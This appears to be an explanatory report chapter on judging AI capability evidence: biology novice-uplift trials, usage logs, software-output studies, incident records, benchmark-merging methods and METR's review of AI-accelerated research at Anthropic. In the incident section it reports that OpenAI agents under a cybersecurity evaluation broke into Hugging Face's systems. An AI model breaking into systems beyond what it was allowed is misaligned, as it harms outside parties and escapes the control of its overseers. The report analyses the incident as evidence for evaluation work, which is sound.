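Governments and AI developers worry that chatbots could help untrained people carry out dangerous laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The participants spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 working without human guidance on five tasks that stand in for steps in producing a virus. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

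Three of the five tasks formed the core sequence, which 4 of the 77 people with AI completed (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is compatible with anything from AI cutting success by about three quarters to AI more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the observed rates, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

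Other measures suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of those without AI, a difference that just misses the usual threshold for significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. A statistical model that pooled the tasks gave an estimated success rate 1.4 times as high with AI, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one. Confirming a rise of that size in the core sequence, from 6.6% to about 9.2%, would take roughly 1,600 people in each group.

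Between the second and eighth weeks, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense for skills that are easier to copy from a video than from written instructions.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a much larger effect in a trial of biology tasks done on a computer. Access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.4. Unlike the patients in the medical trial, novices with AI often did about as well as the models alone. The gap between a model alone and a person using it may be smaller when the task is itself a written question.

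### After the models change

By the time these trials were published, developers had replaced the models tested in them. Bean and colleagues ran their trial between August and October 2024 and published it in February 2026. The available models also changed during the eight-week laboratory trial, when participants gained access to GPT-5 in August and to Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end.

Estimates of effect size go out of date soonest. Hong and colleagues' upper limit of about 2.6 applies to mid-2025 models and to novices with four hours of training in using them, and they warn against treating it as a worst case. METR's 19% slowdown is likewise specific to early 2025. Bean and colleagues call their figures a lower bound on performance because newer models will probably do better on medical benchmarks, but they don't know whether the improvement will reach users.

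The data give some reason to doubt that a better model would be enough to help users. Working alone, GPT-4o chose the right response to a scenario 16 percentage points more often than Llama 3 did, yet neither model's users differed significantly from the control group. If that is because people leave out important symptoms, a newer model will help them only if it asks better questions. Developers can improve and test a model's questions, whichever model revealed the problem.

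Results from the AI-free groups also remain somewhat useful. Those from the 76 novices who had only the internet show how hard the laboratory tasks are, and researchers could use them to decide how many people a later trial needs. Reusing them in place of a new control group would be riskier, because the next volunteers might differ in skill or motivation.

Comparing each new model with the one before it, as METR's pilot did, could keep an older estimate up to date. If a trial had found that people work 1.5 times as fast with Opus 4.6 as without AI, and they work 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6 on the same task, the combined uplift would be 2.7 times. The errors multiply too, so if each figure could be off by 30%, the product could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 4.6. Someone would therefore have to run another trial with people working without AI every few model generations.

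## What records of deployed use show

Records of ordinary use build up without an experiment and, unlike trials, cover the products people have now. What they can prove depends on the kind of record.

| Record | Examples | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | Conversations, an agent's actions, how long it works before stopping | What people ask a system to do and how it responds | Whether the result was right, and how the system would do on work nobody gave it |
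| Measures of output | Lines of code, code changes, documents | That people produce more than before | Whether the extra output is useful, and whether AI caused it |
| Measures of final outcome | Software releases, completed projects, customers' use | That an organisation achieved more, or didn't | Which part of the process was responsible |
| Incident reports | Crashes, break-ins, wrong refunds | That a system did something at least once | How often it happens |

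### How developers read usage logs

Developers can't read millions of conversations, so they take a sample and have a language model classify it. Anthropic's tool for this, Clio, summarises each sampled conversation, groups similar summaries and labels the groups, and staff see the groups instead of individual exchanges. Anthropic's Economic Index uses Clio to match conversations to a US government list of job tasks and reports how much use falls under each task.

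The results depend on which conversations are in the sample, because people who chat with Claude in a browser use it for different work than companies that call it from their own software. The classifying model also receives only the text of the conversation. That text can show that a user asked for a spreadsheet formula and said thank you, but usually not whether the formula gave the right answer in the user's spreadsheet.

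According to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), Clio's developers warn that the patterns it finds may not hold for AI systems with different abilities and users. They also say that using broad groups protects users' privacy but hides unusual cases.

Logs of agents also record how long an agent works before it stops or a person interrupts it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the 99.9th-percentile stretch in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The median was about 45 seconds. The growth was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic doubts that better models fully explain it and thinks models could already work alone for longer than people let them. Unlike time horizons, these figures measure the agent's own working time, and a long stretch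 may mean that the agent was stuck.

Some logs record only activity. *Evolving with AI* (2026) uses the number of characters programmers typed as a stand-in for productivity. That number rose by 587 a month among those who used AI tools and by 75 a month among those who didn't. The programmers chose whether to use AI, so the tools may not have caused the difference, and the number of characters typed doesn't measure how much work was finished.

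### People choose what to delegate

Success rates in usage logs are usually too high as estimates of ability, because people give a system the work they expect it to do well. Let v_t be the share of an organisation's work that is of type t, d_t the fraction of that work people give to the system, and p_t the system's success rate on it. Then

success rate in the logs = Σ v_t d_t p_t ÷ Σ v_t d_t

while the success rate on all the organisation's work would be Σ v_t p_t. The two are equal if people delegate the same fraction of every type of task.

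Suppose an office has 60 routine jobs and 40 hard ones. Its agent succeeds on 90% of routine jobs and 30% of hard ones, and the staff give it 54 routine jobs and 6 hard ones. A new model then raises the success rate on hard jobs to 60%.

| | Hard jobs delegated | Success rate in the logs | Success rate if the agent did all 100 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 6 of 40 | 84% | 66% |
| New model, same habits | 6 of 40 | 87% | 78% |
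| New model, once staff trust it | 30 of 40 | 79% | 78% |

The success rate in the logs rises by only 3 points at first, because staff rarely give the agent the jobs it has improved on. Once they do, the rate falls below its starting level, even though the agent is much better. A manager who looked only at the logs might conclude that the new model was worse.

Reweighting by task type, as a buyer might do with a benchmark score, helps only partly. Six hard jobs are too few for a reliable estimate, and the staff probably picked the easiest of the 40. The logs also can't show whether a system can do a type of work that nobody has delegated to it.

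Selection also makes good results for agent-written code harder to interpret. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) examined what happened to code from five agents after projects had accepted it, and did not find the maintenance problems that many people feared. The study suggests that agents may write cautious, conventional code or that people may give them small, well-specified tasks, but it can't separate the two explanations.

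### Three studies of software output

Software companies record each stage of their work, so researchers can check whether extra output becomes a finished product. A programmer saves changes as a commit and submits one or more commits for review in a pull request. Reviewers decide whether to merge the changes into the main code, and the team later publishes a release.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combines data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers with records of their AI use. Its matched event study compares developers around the time they adopt a tool with similar developers. Autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types, raised commits by 40%. The cumulative gain reached 140% with agents that work alongside the programmer and 180% with agents that work on their own.

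The gain shrank at later stages, to about 50% for projects and 30% for releases. If a developer used to make 100 commits and 10 releases in some period, these gains would bring the totals to 280 commits and 13 releases, more than doubling the number of commits per release. The drop is even steeper when measured from lines of code. For agents that work alongside the programmer, IT Brew reports increases of 741% in lines of code, 65% in pull requests and 20% in releases.

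Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces, where the number of new apps rose moderately but total usage did not. Total usage is a demanding test because people have limited time for apps, and a good new one may replace an old one. These figures come from the May 2026 version of the paper. In October, Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026) described the study as covering more than 500,000 developers, so a later version may have different numbers.

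Chen and Stratton compared more than 700 firms before and after they adopted AI tools, using data from 2021 to March 2026 from Jellyfish, a company that sells software for tracking engineering work. After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. The rate at which firms completed the work items in their planning software did not change significantly, though a small rise is still possible. According to the UA.News report *Study*, the items did not become larger or more complex either, so larger or more complex items do not explain the lack of a significant change.

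TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that the average time from submitting a pull request to merging it grew by 49%, from 7.03 to 10.48 days. Reviewers asked for corrections on nearly twice the share of pull requests and wrote 35% more comments on each. The share of employees who review code grew by 14%.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company that set out in June 2025 to double its merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase.

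Comparing developers who used AI with those who didn't would have exaggerated its effect, because the early adopters were already nearly two standard deviations more productive. Instead, He and colleagues compared each developer's output with the same person's output before adopting AI, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed. Using this method, which they prefer, they estimate that AI use at its April 2026 level multiplied output by 1.46.

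Two other methods compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI. They give average gains of about 14% and 18%, but neither gain is statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use. AI probably raised output at this company, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so people don't seem to have split their work into smaller pull requests to reach the public target. But spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. Each pull request therefore cost more than ten times as much in Claude Code fees.

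| | Demirer and colleagues | Chen and Stratton | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | Over 100,000 GitHub developers | Over 700 firms | 802 developers at one firm |
| Comparison | Adopters with similar developers | Each firm before and after adoption | Each developer before and after, adjusted for colleagues |
| Output | Commits up 180% | Lines of code up 30%, pull requests up 23% | Pull requests per developer up 46% (preferred estimate) |
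| Final outcome | Releases up 30%, total app usage flat | No significant change in completed work items | Not measured |
| Review | Human work limits the gain, on the authors' reading | Time to merge up 49% | Load per reviewer doubled |

### Why more code did not become more software

A flat outcome could mean that the agents' code is poor. Reviewers in Chen and Stratton's study sent back far more pull requests, which fits METR's finding that maintainers reject many changes that pass automated tests. But at the company He and colleagues studied, pull requests labelled as AI-written did not need more rounds of review, and the share of pull requests that undid earlier work fell slightly.

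That second result is weaker evidence of quality than it looks, because people at the company were checking the code less. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Damage can also build up slowly. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) cites a study in which an early gain in development speed came with a lasting rise in code complexity.

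Another explanation is that people can't review code as fast as agents write it. *Queue & AI* (2026) describes the bottleneck as moving from generating work to verifying it. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simple version of such a model, where the two count equally,

Y = ((A^−3 + H^−3) / 2)^(−1/3)

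Y is output, A is the AI's contribution and H is human effort, and all three start at 1. If A rises to 2.8 and H stays at 1, Y rises by only 24%. Even if A were unlimited, Y would rise by only 26%.

Review delays can grow quickly even when the workload grows slowly. In Chen and Stratton's data, pull requests rose by 23% and the share of staff reviewing them by 14%, so each reviewer had about 8% more to handle if staff numbers stayed the same. In the simplest queue model, the average time to get through the queue is proportional to 1 ÷ (1 − u), where u is the share of capacity in use. If reviewers were already busy 80% of the time, 8% more work would raise u to about 86% and make the wait about 46% longer. This calculation ignores reviewers' other work, but it shows that the 49% delay doesn't require a huge increase in code.

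The review delay alone does not explain why firms completed no more work, because a longer but stable queue still releases as many pull requests as enter it. Review could have kept completions flat only if the backlog kept growing or if reviewing took time that people would otherwise have spent finishing work. The extra reviewers make the second explanation plausible. The remaining possibility is that much of the extra code did not help complete anything the firm had planned.

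Firms may also need time to reorganise. At He and colleagues' company, the estimated gain in pull requests was 1.51 times after three months of using AI, 1.55 after six and 1.99 after nine. He and colleagues compare this with the computers that firms bought from the 1970s to the 1990s, which raised productivity only once firms had changed how they worked. By March 2026, 95% of Chen and Stratton's firms had adopted agents, but many were still working out how to use them. The growth in pull requests doesn't show that more finished products will follow.

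Automating code review is the most obvious way to reorganise, and the evidence for it is mixed. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 people, 82% of whom had used AI for review, and found no link between using it and having less trouble with review volume. Overloaded reviewers may be the ones who turn to AI, which would hide a benefit. Skipping review seems worse. In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026), projects that merged agents' code without review had the largest maintenance burden from it, although these projects may be careless in other ways too.

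Slower review is the best documented of these explanations, but the three studies can't show how much of the flat outcome it accounts for. A firm could find out by giving extra reviewers to randomly chosen teams and checking whether they complete more work than the others. For a company deciding whether to pay for agents, a flat outcome counts against them whatever the cause. But it is much weaker evidence about the agents' capability, since slow approvals would hold up even a perfect programmer.

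### What an incident proves

A confirmed incident, like a genuine success in a test, proves that a system can do something in at least one set-up. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. This proves that such agents can break into a real company's systems. But because the agents were working together, it is one event, and 700 in 1,200 is not a success rate.

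An incident rate requires a count of opportunities as well as incidents. Suppose agent A has caused 12 reported incidents in 120,000 tasks and agent B has caused 4 in 10,000. A's reported rate is 1 in 10,000 and B's is 1 in 2,500, so A looks four times safer. But if A's operator notices only a fifth of its incidents and B's operator notices all of them, A's true count is about 60 and its rate is 1 in 2,000, slightly worse than B's. B's rate is also uncertain because it is based on only four incidents. The 95% interval for its expected count is about 1 to 10, so the data don't establish which agent is safer.

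Public databases of AI incidents rarely contain the data this calculation needs. Each database has its own inclusion criteria, and a participant in one of the workshops Rao and colleagues report on complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. The number of entries may therefore rise because of wider use or more news coverage, even if the systems have become safer.

### What a record needs to support a claim about ability

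*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in self-driving cars, for which US regulators have collected records for years. California required companies testing such cars to report disengagements, occasions when the automated system stops driving or a person takes over. People used the reports to rank companies, although the state's motor vehicle department says they describe each company's own activity and are not comparisons. A company that tests on quiet roads will report fewer disengagements than an equally good rival in a busy city.

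Early crash reports to the federal road safety agency may be incomplete or unverified, several reports may describe the same crash, and some companies have better access to crash information than others. The counts also aren't adjusted for distance driven.

Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", which starts from the claim and works back to the evidence it needs, as Kane's approach to validity does. The right-hand column below applies their requirements to an invented claim that one refund agent makes fewer mistakes than another.

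| Requirement | Why it matters for self-driving cars | For a refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| An outcome that represents the ability | A disengagement may be a sensible precaution | Record whether each refund was correct, since a customer who stops writing may have given up |
| A count of opportunities | More miles mean more chances to crash | Count every request, including those the agent passed to staff |
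| The conditions of use | Roads, weather and places differ | Record the type of request, the language and the product version |
| How errors come to light | Companies learn about crashes in different ways | Check a random sample of refunds as well as the complaints |
| Access and independence | The operator holds the mileage data and has an interest in the result | Say who chose the comparison, and let an outsider repeat the analysis |

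A study of 7.14 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver comes closer to this standard, because it compared their crash rate with a benchmark for human drivers. The calculation depended on Waymo's own mileage data, so the company with the most at stake was involved. Lin and colleagues would not exclude operators, since nobody else has the data, but want them to disclose their definitions and methods so that others can check the result.

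Operators also have to record the number of opportunities at the time, because they often can't reconstruct it afterwards. Even good records may cover too little use to measure rare events. Lin and colleagues cite research showing that it would take hundreds of millions of miles to demonstrate a difference in the risk of severe crashes. Theirs is a position paper based on one industry, and they have not tested the contract on language models or office agents. However, the contract's requirements follow from how rates and comparisons work, so most of them should apply to those systems too.

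### What NIST found about monitoring

Few organisations have agreed methods for collecting such records. Rao and colleagues wrote their report, also known as NIST AI 800-4, at CAISI. They reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They sort monitoring into six kinds, according to whether it checks that a system

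- still works as intended,
- provides a consistent service,
- is transparent to people and gives them good results,
- withstands attack and misuse,
- complies with laws and rules,
- has good effects on a large scale.

The most general gap they found is a lack of trusted standards. Participants said it is often unclear what to monitor, how to monitor it, and how to respond to unusual results. The right measures also depend on how a system is used, so a company can't simply copy another's. AI systems also give variable results, and few people quantify that variation.

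Information is also scattered. A developer may not know how a customer uses its model unless the customer says so, and the customer knows little about the model's inner workings or training data. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and a business customer's contract may also forbid sharing the logs. When staff use AI on personal accounts or devices, that use never enters their employer's records.

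Monitoring gets harder when use expands quickly, because people can't check every output. Companies also face competitive pressure to release products, and monitoring costs money and needs trained staff. The workshops paid more attention than the literature to how people interact with AI systems, and Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected the subject.

The report collects what practitioners said and published. It doesn't measure how many organisations monitor their systems well, or whether monitoring catches the failures that matter. But the gaps it describes make deployed performance hard to estimate, because the developer often holds the usage logs while only the customer knows whether the work turned out right. A customer that wants both kinds of information can ask for access to the logs when it signs the contract and start recording outcomes before its staff begin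 using the system.

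## Combining the evidence into one estimate

A company may end up with a vendor's score, an outside test, a pilot and some months of records, all giving different figures for one agent. Averaging them would be a mistake, because they measure different things and some share the same errors. Evaluators have no agreed method for combining them, but this order of work avoids the worst mistakes:

1. State the claim and the configuration, for example "On default settings, the current version writes fixes that our reviewers accept with under ten minutes of changes".
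2. List the evidence that bears on the claim, with the model version, scaffold and grader behind each figure.
3. Note which way each item probably errs as evidence for this claim.
4. Group the items that share a flaw, and count each group once.
5. Make an estimate, giving most weight to the evidence closest to the claim.
6. Give a range that allows for errors in the evidence as well as for chance.
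7. Write down what would change the estimate, such as a new model version.

The third step can be useful even before any calculation. If a hurried outside test, which probably underestimates capability, gives 50%, and the vendor's carefully tuned run gives 70%, the agent's capability on those tasks probably lies between them. Two figures that err in the same direction don't provide such a range, even if they agree.

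### When agreement counts

Suppose four sources estimate an agent's success rate and each is typically off by 10 points. If their errors are unrelated, the average of the four is typically off by only 5 points. If the errors tend to go the same way, the typical error of an average of n sources is

σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

where σ is the typical error of one source and ρ is the correlation between the errors. With a correlation of 0.8, the average of the four is off by about 9.2 points, so the extra three sources have added almost nothing. An error that all four share completely, such as a test suite that ignores code quality, doesn't shrink at all.

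Sources that look separate sometimes report the same measurement. In a post on Anthropic's Claude Mythos, the writer Benjamin Todd compared the model's progress on two indices that each merge many benchmarks into one score, one on Epoch AI's scale and one from Anthropic. The model seemed to be on trend on the first and well ahead of trend on the second. A reader replied that both charts used Anthropic's data points, and that one chart had converted them to the other's scale. Neither chart could therefore confirm or contradict the other.

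Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several trend curves to each of four capability measures, compared how well the curves predicted data not used to fit them, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. Agreement among these three measures is stronger evidence than three scores from one benchmark, because a fault in one measure need not affect the others. It would be weaker evidence if all three consisted mostly of tasks with checkable answers, where reasoning models may have gained the most.

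The correlation between two sources' errors is usually a guess. A practical substitute is to look for a single fault that would make both sources wrong. A weak test suite, for example, would make both a vendor's score and an outsider's rerun of the same benchmark wrong. Such a fault is much harder to think of when the sources are a benchmark score and a review by the company's own engineers.

### Merging benchmarks with item response theory

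Averaging benchmark scores is misleading when models have taken different tests. Suppose model A scores 90% on an easy test and model B scores 40% on a hard one. If a third model scored 90% on the easy test and 40% on the hard one, A and B are probably about equally able, even though A's average is 50 points higher.

Item response theory extends this reasoning to many models and tasks. In the simplest version, which CAISI uses, each model has one ability, θ, and each task has one difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is the logistic function of the difference:

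p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded passes and failures. CAISI's chart of progress over time used 35 models and 16 benchmarks.

CAISI scales its ratings so that each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task, which are the ratio of successes to failures. GPT-5.5 is rated 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro is rated 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are 3^(460/200), or about 12.5, times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5's odds would be about 12.5 to 1, a success rate of about 93%. Each rating has a 95% margin of error of 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the 95% interval for the gap is about 420 to 500 points, which corresponds to an odds ratio between about 10 and 16.

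A 12.5-fold difference in the odds of solving a task looks smaller in ordinary scores. If V4 Pro solved half the tasks in a benchmark 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, it would average 50%. With odds 12.5 times as high on each task, GPT-5.5 would solve the two halves 99% and 58% of the time and average 79%. These averages are close to CAISI's PortBench scores of 44% for V4 Pro and 78% for GPT-5.5.

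The main objection to a single rating is that it hides uneven ability. The formula assumes that GPT-5.5 has the same advantage in mathematics as in hacking. In CAISI's results, GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by 33 to 39 points on ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and the cyber test, but by only 0 to 3 points on the three mathematics tests. High scores leave little room for a lead, but they can't fully explain the small gaps in mathematics. Both models scored 96% on one mathematics test, where the rating gap would put GPT-5.5 above 99% unless the last few problems are faulty. A buyer who needs a model for mathematics would therefore gain little from paying for GPT-5.5's lead.

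CAISI says it chose the one-ability version for its simplicity and strong predictive performance. Desai and colleagues' finding that benchmarks of different skills rank models similarly also gives it some support. A single rating is a reasonable way to follow progress across years of models. Someone choosing a model for one kind of work should look at the results by field, or at a version of the method with several abilities, like the one Meta tried on its data agent.

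The method also can't detect a bad test. It treats a task with a broken grader as a very hard task, and a memorized answer as a sign of ability.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same theory to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. CAISI controlled the scaffold and token budget in all its tests, while Epoch AI also uses scores that other people publish. The ECI therefore covers more models and benchmarks, but the test set-ups vary more. Unlike a gap in CAISI's scores, a gap in ECI points doesn't convert to a single odds ratio, because benchmarks differ in how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones.

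Small gaps in ECI mean little. In a table from Epoch AI, the December 2024 version of Gemini 2.0 Flash scores 135.2, with an interval from 124.3 to 136.9. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 134.3, with an overlapping interval from 129.9 to 138.7.

### A worked pilot

A company can't use an index to work out how many of an agent's fixes its own reviewers would accept. In this invented example, a vendor reports that its coding agent fixes 80% of bugs on a public benchmark. The company wants to know how often the agent will write a fix that the company's reviewers can use after minor changes, so it tries the agent on 60 bugs from its own records.

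| Evidence | Result | Likely error for this claim | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's benchmark score | 80% | Too high | Automated tests |
| Outsider's rerun of the benchmark | 77% | Too high | Automated tests |
| Earlier gaps between tests and reviewers | 24 to 35 points | Either way, since they come from other projects and older models | Human review elsewhere |
| The company's pilot | 33 usable fixes in 60 | Either way, since it is small | Human review in-house |

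The rerun makes it unlikely that the vendor misreported its score, but it uses the same tests, so it doesn't measure whether reviewers would accept the fixes. Subtracting the gaps of 24 or 35 points found in METR's study of maintainers from the vendor's 80% gives 56% or 45%. METR's rougher finding that maintainers would reject about half of the passing fixes gives 40%. The company starts from 50%, but has little confidence in that figure because the gaps differed so much between projects.

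A Beta distribution is a convenient way to express such a starting estimate, or prior. Beta(a, b) carries about as much weight as a observed successes and b observed failures, and its mean is a / (a + b). The company chooses Beta(5, 5), which has a mean of 50% and counts as much as results on ten bugs. It puts most of its probability on true rates between about 21% and 79%.

To update the estimate, the company adds the pilot's 33 successes and 27 failures:

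Beta(5 + 33, 5 + 27) = Beta(38, 32)

The new mean is 38 ÷ 70, or 54%, and the 95% interval runs from about 43% to 66%. If the agent pays for itself only when reviewers can use more than half of its fixes, there is about a 76% chance that it does. The prior already includes the vendor's 80%, so adding that figure again as new data would count it twice.

The company can check how much the answer depends on the prior by trying others:

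| Prior | What it assumes | Estimate after the pilot | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | Nothing is known in advance | 55% | 42% to 67% |
| Beta(5, 5) | About 50%, held weakly | 54% | 43% to 66% |
| Beta(8, 2) | The vendor's 80%, held weakly | 59% | 47% to 70% |
| Beta(50, 50) | About 50%, held firmly | 52% | 44% to 60% |
| Beta(80, 20) | The vendor's 80%, held firmly | 71% | 63% to 77% |

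The weak priors all give similar estimates because the pilot's 60 bugs outweigh ten imaginary ones. The last row differs because it treats the vendor's score as equivalent to 100 of the company's own bugs. The pilot contradicts that assumption. If the true rate on these bugs were 80%, the agent would produce 33 or fewer usable fixes in only about one in 100,000 pilots. When the prior and the data conflict this badly, the company should find out why before combining them.

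#### Which bugs went into the pilot

The choice of tasks can affect the estimate more than the prior does. Suppose 45 of the 60 bugs were small and 15 were large, and the agent produced usable fixes for 30 of the small ones and 3 of the large ones. If half of the company's real bugs are large, the expected success rate is the average of 67% and 20%, or about 43%. That is at the bottom of the main calculation's interval, which allowed for chance but not for an unrepresentative sample.

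Outcomes for bugs from the same project also tend to be similar. If the 60 bugs came from six projects, ten from each, and outcomes within a project have a correlation of 0.1, the sample gives only about as much information as 32 independent bugs. The estimate stays at 54%, but the interval widens to between 39% and 69%. Drawing bugs at random from last quarter's records, across all projects, would largely fix both problems.

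#### After a model update

If the vendor then replaces the model, the old pilot is weaker evidence about the new version. One way to allow for this is to shrink the old counts. Keeping a quarter of their weight turns Beta(38, 32) into Beta(9.5, 8), which has the same mean but a wider interval, from about 31% to 76%. If a new pilot then gives 21 usable fixes in 30, the estimate becomes 64%, with an interval from 50% to 77%. Keeping the old results at full weight would give 59%, which would understate a real improvement.

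A capability index can give a forecast in the meantime. If the new version rates 100 points higher on CAISI's scale, its odds of success should be about 1.7 times as high, which would raise a 54% success rate to 67%. The gain will be smaller if the company's bugs vary widely in difficulty, and it may not appear at all if the rating rose because the model got better at mathematics. The quarter weight is also a judgment, but a company with records of earlier updates can set it by checking how much its success rate changed after each one.

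### METR's review inside Anthropic

METR faced a much harder version of this problem in 2026, when it tried to estimate how fast Anthropic was improving its models and how much of that speed came from AI. According to Infobae, METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published their report on 5 November. The newsletter writer thezvi quotes METR's text at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better ones.

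METR's main estimate is that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The sources behind the estimate included:

- benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had not released,
- records of training computation and of improvements in training efficiency,
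- counts of code changes, and spending on AI agents,
- surveys in which teams estimated how much AI helped them,
- about 15 interviews with key staff, on topics agreed in advance that left out the most sensitive ones.

The clearest public figure comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall range of 1.3 to 3 is wider, which makes sense because the 95% interval covers only uncertainty about the trend, and METR also has doubts about what the index measures.

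Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7 times. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. But both figures use the same index and cover the same company, so METR's mostly updates Anthropic's rather than independently confirming it.

METR gave little weight to polls in which Anthropic's staff reported working about 12 times as fast with AI. That figure had doubled in a few months, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. Even if the staff answered honestly, the effect on the company could be much smaller. For example, if AI makes half of a researcher's work 12 times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole job goes only 1.8 times faster.

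Counts of code need a similar conversion. Anthropic reports that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In an argument listed in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa concludes from this figure that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. His estimate applies to individuals, not to the pace of the company's research.

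METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It attributes most of the current acceleration to the use of AI. Its best guess is about 80%, but it calls that number very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. The researchers it interviewed mostly used AI as an assistant, not as a replacement.

*Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a uncutnews.ch repost of METR's text in German translation with commentary by others, includes METR's list of ways its estimate could be wrong. The estimate could be too high because the index favours tasks with checkable answers, because causes other than AI contributed, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. If the normal pace was 25% above the measured one, the index result would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5. The estimate could be too low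 because some growth rates have risen recently, or because the index has sometimes grown more slowly than models' real-world effects.

### What readers can rely on

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and describe which findings depended on the redacted evidence. METR writes that much of this evidence allowed several plausible readings, that its own staff still disagreed, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgment far more than is ideal.

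| METR's conclusion | Public support | How far a reader can rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models are improving faster on well-specified tasks | The index trend and its interval | Fairly far, though outsiders can't check the unreleased models' scores |
| The pace is about twice the earlier one | The same trend, plus METR's judgment | As a range from 1.3 to 3 |
| AI causes most of the speed-up | Interviews, and METR's exclusion of training computation | Mostly on METR's word |
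| Nothing seen is likely to stop progress in the next 12 months | Very little, since Anthropic redacted the analysis | Weakly, since METR itself is not confident |

Thezvi argues that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR's findings can't support a date that precise. They concern well-specified tasks, the cause of the speed-up is uncertain, and METR believes AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. The findings still have some value despite the redactions. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so their prior beliefs are unlikely to explain the result.

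ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports the reply of Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says that publishing what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and give other developers a roadmap for going faster. The second reason is serious if the acceleration is dangerous, but it doesn't give readers grounds to trust the company to decide which evidence counts as a roadmap, especially since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month.

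METR's other review, released the same day, gives some reason not to rely on the company's documents alone. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and other internal data, and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

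### Independence and access

Evaluators need access to what a developer knows and the independence to publish what they find, and these needs can conflict. METR takes no payment for its evaluations and relies on donations. But METR's *Featured Research* discloses that companies provide the access and tokens it uses, and a company that dislikes a report could refuse to cooperate on the next one.

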